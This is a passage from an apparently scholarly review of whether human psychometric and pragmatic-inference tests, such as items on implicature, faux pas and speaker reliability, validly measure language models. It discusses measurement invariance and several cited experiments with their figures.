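Here $\xi$ is the respondent's level of the ability, and $\lambda_i$, the loading, is how strongly the ability affects the answer. The baseline $b_i$ is how easy the item is whatever the ability, and $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else. Invariance holds if people and models with the same ability have the same chance of each score:

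$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

$F$ is the distribution of scores and $g$ is the group, human or model.

Suppose that, in a group of English learners who seldom catch hints, 40% get the item about Barb right. A model is just as bad at catching hints, but it was trained on thousands of refusals containing the phrase "I have to work", and it gets the item right 95% of the time. Invariance fails because the model is more likely to succeed on the item than learners with the same ability.

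If an item differs only in having a higher baseline for models, it can still separate better models from worse ones, but a tester can't use it to compare a model's score with a person's. If its loading for models is close to zero, it can't separate the models either. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, therefore requires a strong form of invariance, with matching loadings and baselines, before anyone compares average scores for people and models.

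In the position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, first circulated in July 2025, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers routinely give human tests to models without validating them for models. They compare this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

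They describe two things that can go wrong. One is population mismatch. The makers of a psychological test choose and adjust its items by studying the answers of a particular group, such as English-speaking adults, and a model doesn't belong to that group. In Barb's case, a tester may know from trials with people that careless readers tend to pick option C, which reuses words from the story. A model might never pick C, and might tend to pick the literal option instead.

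The other is construct mismatch, in which the attribute itself may not carry over from people to models. Suppose people who understand Barb also tend to understand irony and polite requests, so we can speak of one pragmatic ability. In models, success on the same items might depend on several largely unrelated things, such as familiarity with stock refusals and willingness to draw a conclusion that the text doesn't state. An overall pragmatic score would then not measure a single ability.

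A test produces a score even when both mismatches occur, because scoring requires only a letter for each item, and even randomly chosen letters would do. Personality questionnaires can be more misleading. People's average answers on a scale from 1 to 5 tend to fall near the middle, and many questionnaires reverse some of their items, so that agreeing counts towards a trait on one item and against it on another. A respondent who ticks the same box throughout therefore also scores near the middle. Sühr and colleagues point out that a model can get a "human-like" personality score this way without having any personality.

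As an example of an invariance check, they gave GPT-4 a standard personality questionnaire 100 times. One item, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, is supposed to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on that trait was 0.60, so the trait accounted for about 36% of the variation in answers ($0.60^2$). For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variation.

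This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 470 people differed from one another in personality, whereas the 100 runs came from one model and differed because its output is partly random. If one person filled in the questionnaire a hundred times, the answers would vary with mood and attention, and there is no reason to expect that variation to match the traits on which people differ. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a model as a population is debatable, but add that an earlier study which gave a model various personas didn't find invariance either. They also list choosing a representative sample of models as an unsolved problem, since many of the thousands of public models derive from a few originals. Nobody can run the standard check properly on Barb's item until that problem is solved.

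### New tests or revalidated ones

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to work out which traits distinguish models from one another and to build tests for those traits. Lin makes the milder proposal that researchers may start from a human test but must adapt it and validate it again. In Lin's view, how much evidence they need depends on what they want to claim.

The pharmacy from the previous section would be at the bottom of Lin's scale. It wants to use a model as a tool, so it needs to know that the model agrees with people about what customers' messages mean, and still agrees when someone rewords the instructions. A researcher who claims that the model has the ability to understand implicature needs evidence about what the scores measure. Comparing the model's average score with people's also requires invariance, and claiming that it understands implicature the way people do requires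 evidence about its internal workings.

Lin advises researchers who adapt a test to keep its theoretical core and remove whatever applies only to humans. "I worry about the future" is a poor item for a model because it presupposes a lasting self that the future could harm. The item about Barb needs less adapting because it is not about the respondent.

The two proposals are closer than the position paper's title suggests. Sühr and colleagues expect some of the new traits to overlap with human ones, and they don't object to using a benchmark to rank models as long as nobody claims the ranking measures intelligence. Lin also doesn't allow researchers to assume that a model has a human attribute.

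One objection to tests made only for models is that they would end the comparison with people. The pharmacy's customers are used to human staff and might reasonably want to know whether the model understands hints as well as a pharmacist does. Sühr and colleagues can reply that without invariance the comparison was never valid. Lin proposes keeping part of it by using a "computational analog", a version of the construct that has the same role in the theory but may work by a different mechanism. For implicature, the analog might be the ability to work out from context what a speaker conveys beyond the words, whether or not the system does so by representing the speaker's intentions.

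Both replies work better for personality tests than for implicature tests. A researcher could invent a personality trait for models that has no human counterpart. But what Barb implied depends on how people talk, so a test that dropped human readings would no longer test implicature. A test can still include checks designed for models, to catch shortcuts they are likely to take. If people answer the same checks, researchers can still compare their results with the models' results.

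### Do the scores predict behaviour?

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested three questionnaires in the way Lin recommends. The questionnaires measure sexism, racism and moral values in people, and the researchers gave them to 17 models.

They first tested reliability, meaning whether a respondent gives the same answers when only superficial features of the test change. When they reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as 150 Americans who answered both versions. Ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon also made little difference to most models. Reversing the order of the answer options reduced consistency far more. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism questionnaire.

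The models' scores correlated with one another much as people's do. Models that scored higher for sexism tended to score higher for racism (a rank correlation of 0.47), and those that put more weight on fairness tended to score lower for hostile sexism (−0.37). From these correlations alone, a researcher might have concluded that the questionnaires worked.

Jung and colleagues then compared the scores with how the models behaved when writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving to American cities, and giving advice on moral dilemmas. The correlations between scores and behaviour were weak or negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, scored low on sexism but wrote letters for women that emphasised their warmth, a stereotype that can count against a candidate.

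Seventeen models is a small sample for a study of correlations, and a different selection could have given noticeably different figures. The researchers also used only one task for each trait. The study does show that scores can be related to one another as theory predicts and still give no useful information about behaviour. The researchers suggest that blunt questions about women or race trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. That explanation wouldn't apply to Barb's item, which doesn't ask for an opinion on anything sensitive, so the study doesn't show that pragmatic tests fail in the same way.

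### Right answers for other reasons

The position paper assumes that a human test is at least valid for humans. Mayn and Demberg (2023), in *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning*, found that this can't be taken for granted in pragmatics.

They used a reference game with pictures. In a typical round, the player sees a robot in a red hat, a green monster in a red hat and a purple monster in a scarf. The message is a picture of a red hat. The player knows that the speaker could have sent a picture of the green monster but had no picture of a robot. The red hat must therefore mean the robot, by the same inference that led from "red" to the red square in the earlier game.

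After the main part of the experiment, Mayn and Demberg showed players one such round again and asked why they had made their choice. Of the correct answers whose explanations were clear enough to classify, 27.5% were chosen for reasons that didn't involve the other messages the speaker could have sent. Mostly the player had matched pictures, choosing the robot because its hat faced the same way as the hat in the message, while the monster's hat faced the other way. Most of the players who gave such explanations had near-perfect scores, so their results looked like those of players who had reasoned about the speaker.

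In another version, the speaker had a picture for every feature, including the robot, so the red hat gave no reason to prefer the robot to the green monster. Players who relied on things like resemblance still picked the robot 89% of the time. When Mayn and Demberg replaced the creatures with coloured shapes, explanations like resemblance almost disappeared, and players either reasoned about the speaker or guessed. The difference between easy and hard rounds was about as large as in the original study by Michael Franke and Judith Degen, which supports the earlier finding about people in general. But researchers couldn't tell from the old pictures which individuals had reasoned about the speaker. Mayn and Demberg acknowledge that people's accounts of their own reasoning are not very reliable, but here the results with the changed pictures were consistent with those accounts.

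Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, raise a related doubt about the RSA model. In three experiments, it fitted listeners' answers well, but no better than a model of a literal listener who also considered how likely a speaker was to refer to each object. So a good fit between the RSA model and people's bets is weaker evidence that people reason about speakers than it seems.

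Averages also hide differences between people. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* reports that Franke and Degen's 51 players chose the intended creature 77% of the time in easy rounds and 57% in rounds that needed a further step of reasoning. Individual players were fairly consistent within each kind of round, either guessing or mostly choosing correctly. A model that scored 57% might therefore match the average without resembling many of the players.

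*Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* also raises the possibility that people reason explicitly only in new situations and use stored results for familiar expressions. If so, someone who hears Barb say that she has to work may not think about her alternatives at all. The person and the model would then both be using a shortcut on that item, and a critic who discounts the model's answer for this reason would have to discount the person's too. Any difference between them would have to show up on less familiar items.

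### Wrong answers for other reasons

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a low score that a model can't make an inference. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) came close to an example of this in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, which tested how well GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B tracked what people in stories think. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on hints, irony and false beliefs, but worse than people on faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it.

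In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. Test-takers must then say whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. The correct answer to this kind of question is always no. GPT-4 identified that Jill would be hurt, but tended to answer that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew. GPT-3.5 got nearly everything wrong. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest of the three on most of the other tests, outscored the human participants, with a perfect score in all but one of its 15 sessions.

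Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations for GPT-4's answers. It might be unable to infer what Lisa knew. It might generate several possibilities but be unable to rank them. Or it might identify the most likely one but hold back from committing to it. When they instead asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right.

The rewording alone doesn't settle the matter, because the right answer was still always the same. A model that assumed everyone in a story was ignorant would also have got full marks. So the researchers wrote six new stories, each in three versions. The speaker's remark suggested ignorance in one version, as Lisa's does, knowledge in another, and neither in a neutral version. They gave each story to the models separately and recruited 900 people for comparison.

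GPT-4's answers, like people's, shifted in the right direction when the remark changed. LLaMA2-70B's answers didn't differ reliably between the neutral version and the one suggesting that the speaker knew, and it reported in every version that somebody had said something they shouldn't have. Its excellent score on the original test probably came from a bias towards answering that the speaker didn't know, which happened to match the answer key. LLaMA2-70B therefore scored higher than GPT-4 on the original test even though GPT-4 made better use of the story.

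The new stories also showed how cautious GPT-4 was, even when the question asked only for the likelier explanation:

| Answers of "unsure" or "impossible to tell" | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Remark suggests the speaker didn't know | 4% (11 of 303) | 7% (6 of 90) |
| Neutral remark | 9% (28 of 303) | 47% (42 of 90) |
| Remark suggests the speaker knew | 0% (0 of 298) | 19% (17 of 90) |

GPT-4's caution about the neutral remark is hard to call a mistake, since that remark gives no hint either way. The 19% differs more clearly from how people answer, because in that case the remark did point to an answer. Strachan and colleagues suspect that training against made-up facts is responsible, but they couldn't test this on a closed model. The GPT-4 they used dates from 2023, so the result is more useful as a lesson about tests than as a description of current models.

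Without human answers to the same altered items, a tester can't tell whether an alteration has exposed a weakness of models or just made a story confusing. Lin cites a study in which GPT-4's accuracy on a false-belief problem fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was *on* a box instead of *in* it. Strachan and colleagues also found that GPT models did badly on altered false-belief stories, but 757 people given the same stories failed half of the alterations too.

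### Who decides the right answer?

The answer key for the faux pas test treated a likely inference as the only acceptable answer. Lombardi and Lenci (2026) argue in *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs* that many studies also assume each item has one correct reading, even though people's interpretations of implicatures vary a great deal. One of their examples, from *Evaluating Conversational Implicatures in Large Language Models. Pragmatics or Theory of Mind?* (2026), is "John and Jerry bought a piano". The sentence suggests that they bought one together, but a reader could also suppose that each man bought his own.

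Suppose 60% of readers of a test sentence think the people in it bought something together, 40% are not willing to say so, and the tester counts the majority answer as correct. People score 60% on average. A model that always gives the majority answer scores 100%, and looks better than human because it lacks people's variation. If the tester compares the distributions of answers instead, that model differs from people by 40 percentage points, and a model that gives the two answers in a ratio of 60 to 40 matches them.

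Matching the distribution isn't always what a user needs. If 40% of people would misread an ambiguous message, the pharmacy still wants a model that notices the ambiguity and asks the customer. A 60/40 split could also mean that most readers are sure of one reading and the rest are sure of the other, or that every reader is unsure. A tester who wants to compare a model's uncertainty with people's should therefore ask people how confident they are as well as which reading they prefer. Some disagreement may also come from how an item is written. Arai and Ren describe a story by a human writer in which the intended reading was plausible but depended on unstated assumptions about the characters' tone, relationship and past. Keeping only items on which nearly everyone agrees would remove such stories, but also the cases in which ordinary listeners hesitate.

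Results also depend on the form of the answer. *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature* (2024) tested models on dialogue from a Chinese sitcom. GPT-4 matched people on multiple-choice questions, but most of the models had trouble explaining the implicatures in their own words. CausalLM-14B failed at this despite a high multiple-choice score. Shengguang Wu and colleagues similarly argue that picking the right option doesn't show that a model will respond pragmatically itself. Someone can recognise a tactful reply on a list without being able to think of one. Explaining a remark is a different skill from either, and many people who would react well to Barb would struggle to say why.

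Even with multiple-choice questions, testers can score a model in several ways. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared written answers, several probability-based measures, ratings on a scale and a text-similarity measure in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation of scoring methods*. On pragmatic items, the answers they attributed to a model changed with the method. A researcher who tries several methods and reports the most flattering one can therefore make a model look better than it is. Korde and Resnik (2025), in *On the Dangers of Naïve Replication*, tried to update an earlier study of implicature with newer models, but their results differed enough from the original that they investigated why.

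### Building a better item

A test item that varies what the speaker has seen, as suggested earlier, can avoid most of these problems. It works because, as *How speaker cooperation and knowledge prime scalar implicatures* explains, listeners infer "not all" from "some" only if they assume the speaker is knowledgeable.

Suppose an office is expecting ten parcels, and Nora writes to Priya, "Some of the parcels have arrived." In the first version of the story, Nora has read the whole delivery record, so Priya can infer that some parcels are still missing. In the second version, Nora has read only the first page, so her message implies nothing about the parcels on the other pages. In the third version, which is a control, Nora has read the whole record and her colleague Omar has read only the first page. The control uses nearly the same words about a partly read record, but they describe Omar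 instead of the speaker, so the inference should still hold.

The figures below are invented. They give the percentage of answers in which people or a model conclude that some parcels are missing.

| | Nora read everything | Nora read one page | Nora read everything, Omar one page | Effect of Nora's knowledge (control minus one page) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 30 | 78 | 48 |
| Model A | 95 | 95 | 95 | 0 |
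| Model B | 85 | 40 | 42 | 2 |
| Model C | 55 | 10 | 53 | 43 |

An ordinary test would include only the first version, so model A would score highest and model C lowest. But A gives the same answer whatever Nora knows, so it has probably learned to associate "some" with "not all". B reacts to the mention of an unread record without keeping track of who failed to read it. C is the only model that responds to the speaker's knowledge much as people do. It is also more cautious than people in every version, much as GPT-4 was about faux pas. Subtracting one version's figure from another's largely removes the effect of that caution, because a constant tendency to hold back lowers both figures. In the earlier formula, the baseline $b_i$ cancels out. This works less well when the figures are close to 0 or 100, because they can't go much lower or higher.

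A tester can vary Nora's reliability in the same way, for example by adding that she often misreads the record. In another kind of matched version, Nora cancels the implicature by adding that in fact all the parcels are there. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition and Cancellation* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of such items with expert annotations and human judgements.

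The stories should be new, so that they can't have been in a model's training data, and people should answer both the old and new items. Strachan and colleagues found that LLaMA2-70B did better on new hints than on published ones, which would be odd if it had memorised the published ones. People also found the new hints easier, so the new items were probably easier. If a model writes the new stories, people should check them. Arai and Ren found that human writers were better at making a story support the intended meaning, whereas models came up with more unusual situations and pushed the reader harder towards one interpretation.

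Besides choosing an option, the model should write Priya's reply. If Nora has read everything, a sensible reply might ask which parcels are missing. If she has read one page, it might ask her to look at the rest. Judges should mark the replies without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them, and by a standard that doesn't reward length. Both skills are worth testing because one doesn't guarantee the other. Arai and Ren's models could write plausible scenarios with guidance, but often missed the implied meaning when they had to interpret one. *On the Same Wavelength?*, by Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, uses a game to test understanding and production together. A speaker gives a clue and a listener estimates a position on a scale, so an answer can be nearly right, which a multiple-choice question doesn't allow.

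The parcel stories still need the check that the three questionnaires failed. The pharmacy could give these stories and others like them to a dozen models, have the same models answer a few hundred real messages from customers, and ask pharmacists to count the hints each model missed. If the models that respond more to Nora's knowledge don't miss fewer hints, the pharmacy shouldn't use the stories to choose a model, even if the best scores look human.

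## What models assume about the speaker they interpret

Gvoždiak's objection depends on the claim that models work on different assumptions from people. When a model is the listener, experimenters can test this claim by making an assumption false and seeing whether the model's interpretation changes, as in the story where Nora has read only one page. Researchers have run similar tests with speakers who choose their words badly, state the obvious or have something to hide. These tests compare models with people, who readily adjust their interpretations.

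### How people adjust to an unreliable speaker

When someone says "pick up the tall cup", a listener usually infers that a short cup is nearby too, since "tall" would otherwise be pointless. This inference shows up in eye-tracking data, where listeners look at the tall cup sooner if a short one is on display.

Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, review experiments on how such inferences change with the speaker. Grodner and Sedivy told listeners that a speaker had an impairment that causes language and social problems. The speaker also misnamed objects and kept adding needless words. These listeners showed no sign of the inference. Gardner and colleagues left out the description and found that the speaker's behaviour alone made the inference undetectable.

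Fairchild and Papafragou asked people how much sense it made to write that some people have noses with two nostrils. This is odd because "all" would be true and more informative. Readers were more lenient when they thought the writer was not a native speaker. In a follow-up, both writers had moved from China, but readers were more lenient only toward the one with a strong accent. Evidently, they were responding to the writer's presumed command of English rather than to nationality.

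People also learn which mistakes to expect. Ryskin and colleagues showed some readers sentences in which a speaker had swapped words, such as "rescued by the fireman in the time of nick". When these readers later met "the oven cleaned the grandmother", they were more likely than readers who had seen a mixture of errors to swap the nouns back. In a study by Pogue and colleagues, people who had heard a speaker leave out a necessary adjective expected that speaker to be uninformative with new adjectives too, but hearing a speaker use too many adjectives didn't have the same effect.

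Wu and Cai propose to explain such findings with a version of Bayes' rule. A listener who hears an utterance $u$ judges how likely the speaker is to mean a message $m$:

$$P(m \mid u) \propto P(u \mid m;\, \Pi, \Phi)\; P(m;\, \Pi, \Lambda)$$

Here $\Pi$ stands for who the speaker is, $\Phi$ for how reliably the speaker's words match their intended meaning, and $\Lambda$ for how knowledgeable the speaker is. When $\Phi$ is low, the first factor does less to distinguish the possible messages, so the listener relies more on what such a speaker would probably want to say. The formula represents unreliable wording and limited knowledge separately. A visitor with poor English may know exactly which parcels have come but say it badly, while Nora speaks clearly about things she only partly knows.

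Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues show in *Listeners Adapt to Speakers’ Pragmatic Competence* that people can learn how far to trust a partner within a single session. Their 96 participants played a reference game with two partners in turn, one who chose messages by considering which alternatives would have been clearer and one who picked at random among true messages. The critical rounds worked like the earlier game in which "red" points to the red square rather than the red circle.

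A random partner who sends the ambiguous message still means the "square" in two rounds out of three. A sensible listener should therefore choose the same object with both partners but be less sure with the random one. People mostly chose the same object throughout, but they grew more confident with the careful partner and less confident with the random one. A test that recorded only their choices would have missed most of this adjustment.

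### Two partners who leave things out

In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) adapted a similar experiment for language models. The model builds coloured structures on a grid from written instructions, some of which leave out a colour or a number. For example, one instruction is to stack three green blocks and then build "a yellow stack" to the right of them. Most builders make the yellow stack three blocks high too, because they assume that any unstated detail is the same as in the previous structure.

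The model builds structures from instructions given by two partners. Pragmatic Pia leaves a detail out only when this default gives the right answer. Literal Lisa leaves details out whether or not the model can recover them. Each gives 20 instructions, 8 complete and 12 with something missing. The default is right for all 12 of Pia's incomplete instructions but for only 4 of Lisa's. After each attempt the model sees the correct structure, so it can learn how reliably each partner's omissions indicate the default.

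Bila and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30 sessions each. The models also rated their certainty from 1 to 4. On complete instructions, all three built more than 95% of the structures correctly and gave average ratings above 3.85, whoever the partner was. The differences appeared when something was missing:

| | Default reading with Pia | Default reading with Lisa | Certainty with Pia | Certainty with Lisa |
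|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 3.36 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 70% | 2.92 | 2.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 3.35 | 3.25 |

The certainty figures come from the researchers' statistical model of the ratings. GPT-5.1 adapted much as people had in an earlier study with the same instructions. Its certainty fell as it gained experience with Lisa and recovered with Pia. Gemini's certainty also fell with Lisa, but it kept guessing and remained uncertain after Pia took over, which was unusual among the human participants. Claude barely distinguished between the two partners. People showed the largest difference in certainty between complete and incomplete instructions from Lisa.

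Claude's choices may have been reasonable. When Lisa leaves out a colour, the default is right only a third of the time, but another colour would not necessarily be a better guess. Claude's certainty is harder to defend, because it rated this at about 3.25 out of 4 for structures that the feedback kept showing to be wrong.

In a second experiment, the models could ask one question per instruction instead of rating their certainty. A correct structure earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. Asking a question lost 5 points but always got a correct answer. If a builder's guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$ points on average. Asking and then building correctly earns 5. Asking therefore scores higher on average whenever $p$ is below three quarters, so the best strategy is to ask about Lisa's instructions and follow Pia's without asking.

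| | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures correct | Points per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |

The points in the last column follow from the other columns. A builder who asked only Lisa about missing details and made no errors would score 340. One who asked both partners every time would score 280, and one who never asked and always used the default would score 240. All the models scored below 240. GPT-5.1 had rated its certainty lower with Lisa but never asked her a question. Gemini asked about nearly every missing detail but still got about one structure in seven wrong, so it must also have made errors unrelated to the missing details.

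Bila and colleagues conclude that models can detect an unreliable partner without acting on it. The evidence for this is weaker than for the ratings. The 168 questions they counted across all three models correspond to only four sessions per model, and Claude's extra question to Lisa could easily be due to chance. The comparison with humans is also inexact. In the earlier study, forty people, half of the participants, typed at least one question. They did so on 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's, but they lost no points for asking and received no reply.

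Everything Lisa says in the experiment is literally true, so Grice's assumption that speakers are truthful still holds. The assumptions that fail are that she chooses her words sensibly and that she expects the builder to fill the gaps from the previous structure. GPT-5.1's ratings show that it treated these two assumptions as open to revision but still took what Lisa said as true. Afterwards, all three models described Pia as easier to follow, but their explanation was that Lisa left out more, when both had left out the same amount.

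Bila and colleagues also screened models in a pilot and dropped Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Grok-4.1, which gave top ratings to everything. The results therefore come from three models already known to notice when an instruction was incomplete. The companies that make these three have all since released newer models.

### Giving a model Grice's assumptions

If a model doesn't rely on Grice's assumptions on its own, a researcher can supply them and see whether the model interprets people better. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) did this by splitting interpretation into steps and having a language model carry out most of them.

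In one of their stories, you ask Betsy how your friend Alex's performance at a talent show went, and she answers, "Alex sang a song." The procedure runs as follows:

1. The language model checks Betsy's answer against a list of assumptions, such as that it gives enough information.
2. The procedure picks the most plausible violation. It compares how probable the description of the violation is after Betsy's answer with how probable it is on its own, by calculating $\log \frac{P(a \mid u)}{P(a)}$ for each violation $a$ and answer $u$.
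3. The language model proposes four things that Betsy could be trying to convey, given that violation.
4. The language model matches each proposal to one of the options in a multiple-choice question, and the option with the most matches wins. Here the intended option is that the performance was dull.

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared four lists. One was based on Grice's maxims, and another put similar ideas in more intuitive terms. A third used words from the maxims in irrelevant statements, such as that the answer is relevant to building a house. The fourth was empty, so the model went straight to proposing interpretations. They also asked each model the multiple-choice question with no intermediate steps. They used 24 new stories with five answers each and 20 items on maxims from Hu and colleagues. They also gave the new stories to 285 people.

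The table compares the odds of choosing the intended reading. A figure of 2 would mean the first method doubled the odds, and 1 would mean no difference. The brackets give the range in which the true figure probably lies.

| Comparison | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gricean list against the direct question | 3.5 (3.1 to 3.9) | 0.9 (0.8 to 1.1) | 1.3 (1.1 to 1.6) |
| Gricean list against the empty list | 1.4 (1.2 to 1.6) | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.4) | 0.9 (0.7 to 1.1) |
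| Irrelevant list against the direct question | 2.5 (2.2 to 2.7) | 0.8 (0.7 to 0.9) | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.4) |

Across the three models combined, the Gricean list produced the most accurate answers. But it was no more accurate than the direct question with GPT-4o, and it was not reliably more accurate than an empty list with either GPT-4o or Llama. Even the statements about building a house more than doubled GPT-3.5-turbo's odds of answering correctly. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from making the model generate several interpretations before it chose one.

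Accuracy counts only the intended reading, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted the spread of people's answers. The Gricean list predicted this spread better than the direct question with GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama, but not with GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, it still fit people's answers better than the empty list, though it was not reliably more accurate. This is the study's best evidence that checking the maxims helped a stronger model.

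The first step worked badly where the researchers examined it. GPT-3.5-turbo flagged a violation in more than nine out of ten answers, including plain ones such as "Alex performed really well", whereas people most often found no violation. When Betsy's answer was irrelevant, the procedure often selected a violation other than relevance. Tsvilodub and colleagues speculate that an interpreter may only need to generate good candidate meanings for the situation, without first working out which maxim the speaker broke.

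The study therefore tests whether stating the details of the cooperative principle helps a model, not whether the model already assumes them. GPT-4o may have learned the maxims so well that a reminder was useless, or it may not need them at all, and its results fit both explanations equally well. To distinguish between the two, researchers have to look for situations in which the maxims lead to an unusual conclusion.

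### Saying what everyone already knows

*Large language models fail to derive atypicality inferences in a human-like manner* (Kurch, Ryzhova and Demberg, 2024) uses such a situation. Mary is a journalist who often goes to restaurants after interviews. David sees her leaving a Chinese restaurant and tells a mutual friend, "She ate there!" People normally eat in restaurants, so David's remark seems unnecessary. Listeners can make sense of it by supposing that Mary doesn't usually eat when she goes to a restaurant.

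In Kravtchenko and Demberg's original experiment, people estimated how often Mary usually eats in restaurants, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The average over 24 stories of this kind was 86 without the redundant remark and 72 with it. The effect disappeared in a version in which Mary dislikes eating out, because the remark then gives readers new information.

Kurch and colleagues gave the stories to GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B. None of the models lowered its estimates significantly. The average rose from 94 to 97 for GPT-3.5-turbo and from 88 to 95 for Llama, but neither rise was significant. In many of their explanations, the models took the remark as a sign that Mary usually eats in restaurants. That conclusion is sensible for someone who merely learns that Mary ate in one, since one more meal is mild evidence of a habit, but it doesn't account for David's choice to mention the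 meal.

The models did have the background knowledge. Their estimates were high without the remark and fell when the story said that Mary disliked eating out. When asked whether David's words contained anything redundant, GPT-4 found the redundancy in 18 of the 24 stories, and in all 24 when told there was one. It failed to use this knowledge when the question didn't draw attention to the redundancy.

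Two worked examples seemed to help GPT-4, whose average estimate dropped from 96 to 84 when the remark was present. But when Kurch and colleagues replaced one example with a story about an ordinary, informative remark, the drop shrank to about four points and was no longer reliably larger than the one after a remark about seeing the restaurant's kitchen. They concluded that GPT-4 had probably been copying the pattern of the examples.

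This directly tests whether a listener assumes that speakers choose sensibly between speaking and saying nothing. The models failed, but the comparison has weaknesses. Kurch and colleagues told the models to speculate "based on common knowledge of human behavior", which may have encouraged them to answer with what people typically do. Not all people draw the inference either. In a follow-up that asked people to explain their ratings, 46% of the explanations showed it and 39% didn't.

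All three models are now old. In a later study by Tsvilodub and colleagues, GPT-4o worked through the steps described above and chose the intended reading more often than people did overall. Some of those stories involved excessive detail, as when Betsy describes Alex's singing as "a series of sounds corresponding roughly to the score" of an operatic aria. However, Betsy's answer is obviously strange, and its implied meaning was one of the multiple-choice options, whereas David's remark is ordinary English and a reader has to think of the implied meaning unaided.

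### Assuming that people choose rationally

Models might also treat people as rational in choices other than which words to use. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five models from 2024, using choices that involve no conversation.

One task was to predict which of two gambles people would take, such as a certain 5 dollars or an even chance of winning 10. The researchers used 9,831 problems from a collection of more than 13,000. Under a simple theory of rational choice, people take the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each prize times its probability. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with this theory's predictions.

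In the other task, the models had to infer what someone likes from what they chose. Choosing one sweet over two others shows a stronger liking for it than taking it when nothing else is available. The models compared 47 such choices in pairs, and Liu and colleagues ranked the choices by the results. They ran the task once with sweets and once with electric shocks, then compared the models' rankings with people's rankings from an earlier experiment.

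| Correlations when models reasoned in writing first | Predicted gambles and expected value | Predicted and actual gambles | Inferences about sweets, models and people | Inferences about shocks, models and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
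| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The models expected people to choose between gambles far more rationally than people do. But when they inferred a preference from a choice, the stronger models came very close to human inferences. Liu and colleagues explain this by noting that people also overestimate one another's rationality. The human rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with theories in which the chooser is rational apart from some noise.

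Those theories share their mathematics with the RSA model. They assume that a chooser picks option $j$ with probability

$$P(j) = \frac{\exp(U_j)}{\sum_k \exp(U_k)}$$

where $U_j$ is the total value of what the option contains. An observer then applies Bayes' rule to recover the values, much as an RSA listener does with words. Liu and colleagues' second task is therefore the closest thing in their study to interpretation. It tests whether models assume that a person has a purpose and chooses sensibly, without involving words or common ground.

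The two tasks differ in how much the interpreter has to supply, which may explain why GPT-4o reasoned so well from choices to preferences but GPT-4 missed the point of David's remark. In the task with sweets, the question lists every rejected option and asks what the choice reveals. In the restaurant story, the reader has to notice that David made a choice and that he could have kept quiet. A model might assume rationality only when the question draws attention to it.

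Prompting also affected the results in Liu and colleagues' study. When GPT-4o answered without first reasoning in writing, the correlation between its inferences about sweets and people's inferences fell from 0.97 to 0.65. For gambles, the correlation between its predictions and expected value fell from 0.94 to 0.28. Written reasoning thus made the model interpret choices more as people do, but it also made the model expect gamblers to follow expected value more closely than they do. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o made less rational predictions that were closer to what people had chosen.

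The study compares models' predictions about gambles with what people chose, but not with what people would have predicted. Earlier research suggests that people also expect others to stay closer to expected value than they do themselves, so people may make some of the same errors as the models.

### What the speaker believes and wants

A listener also makes assumptions about what the speaker believes. If Paul asks "Does John know that Julian dances salsa?", Paul seems to believe that Julian does. The impression is weaker if he asks whether John *thinks* so. It also depends on how likely the dancing is, given background facts.

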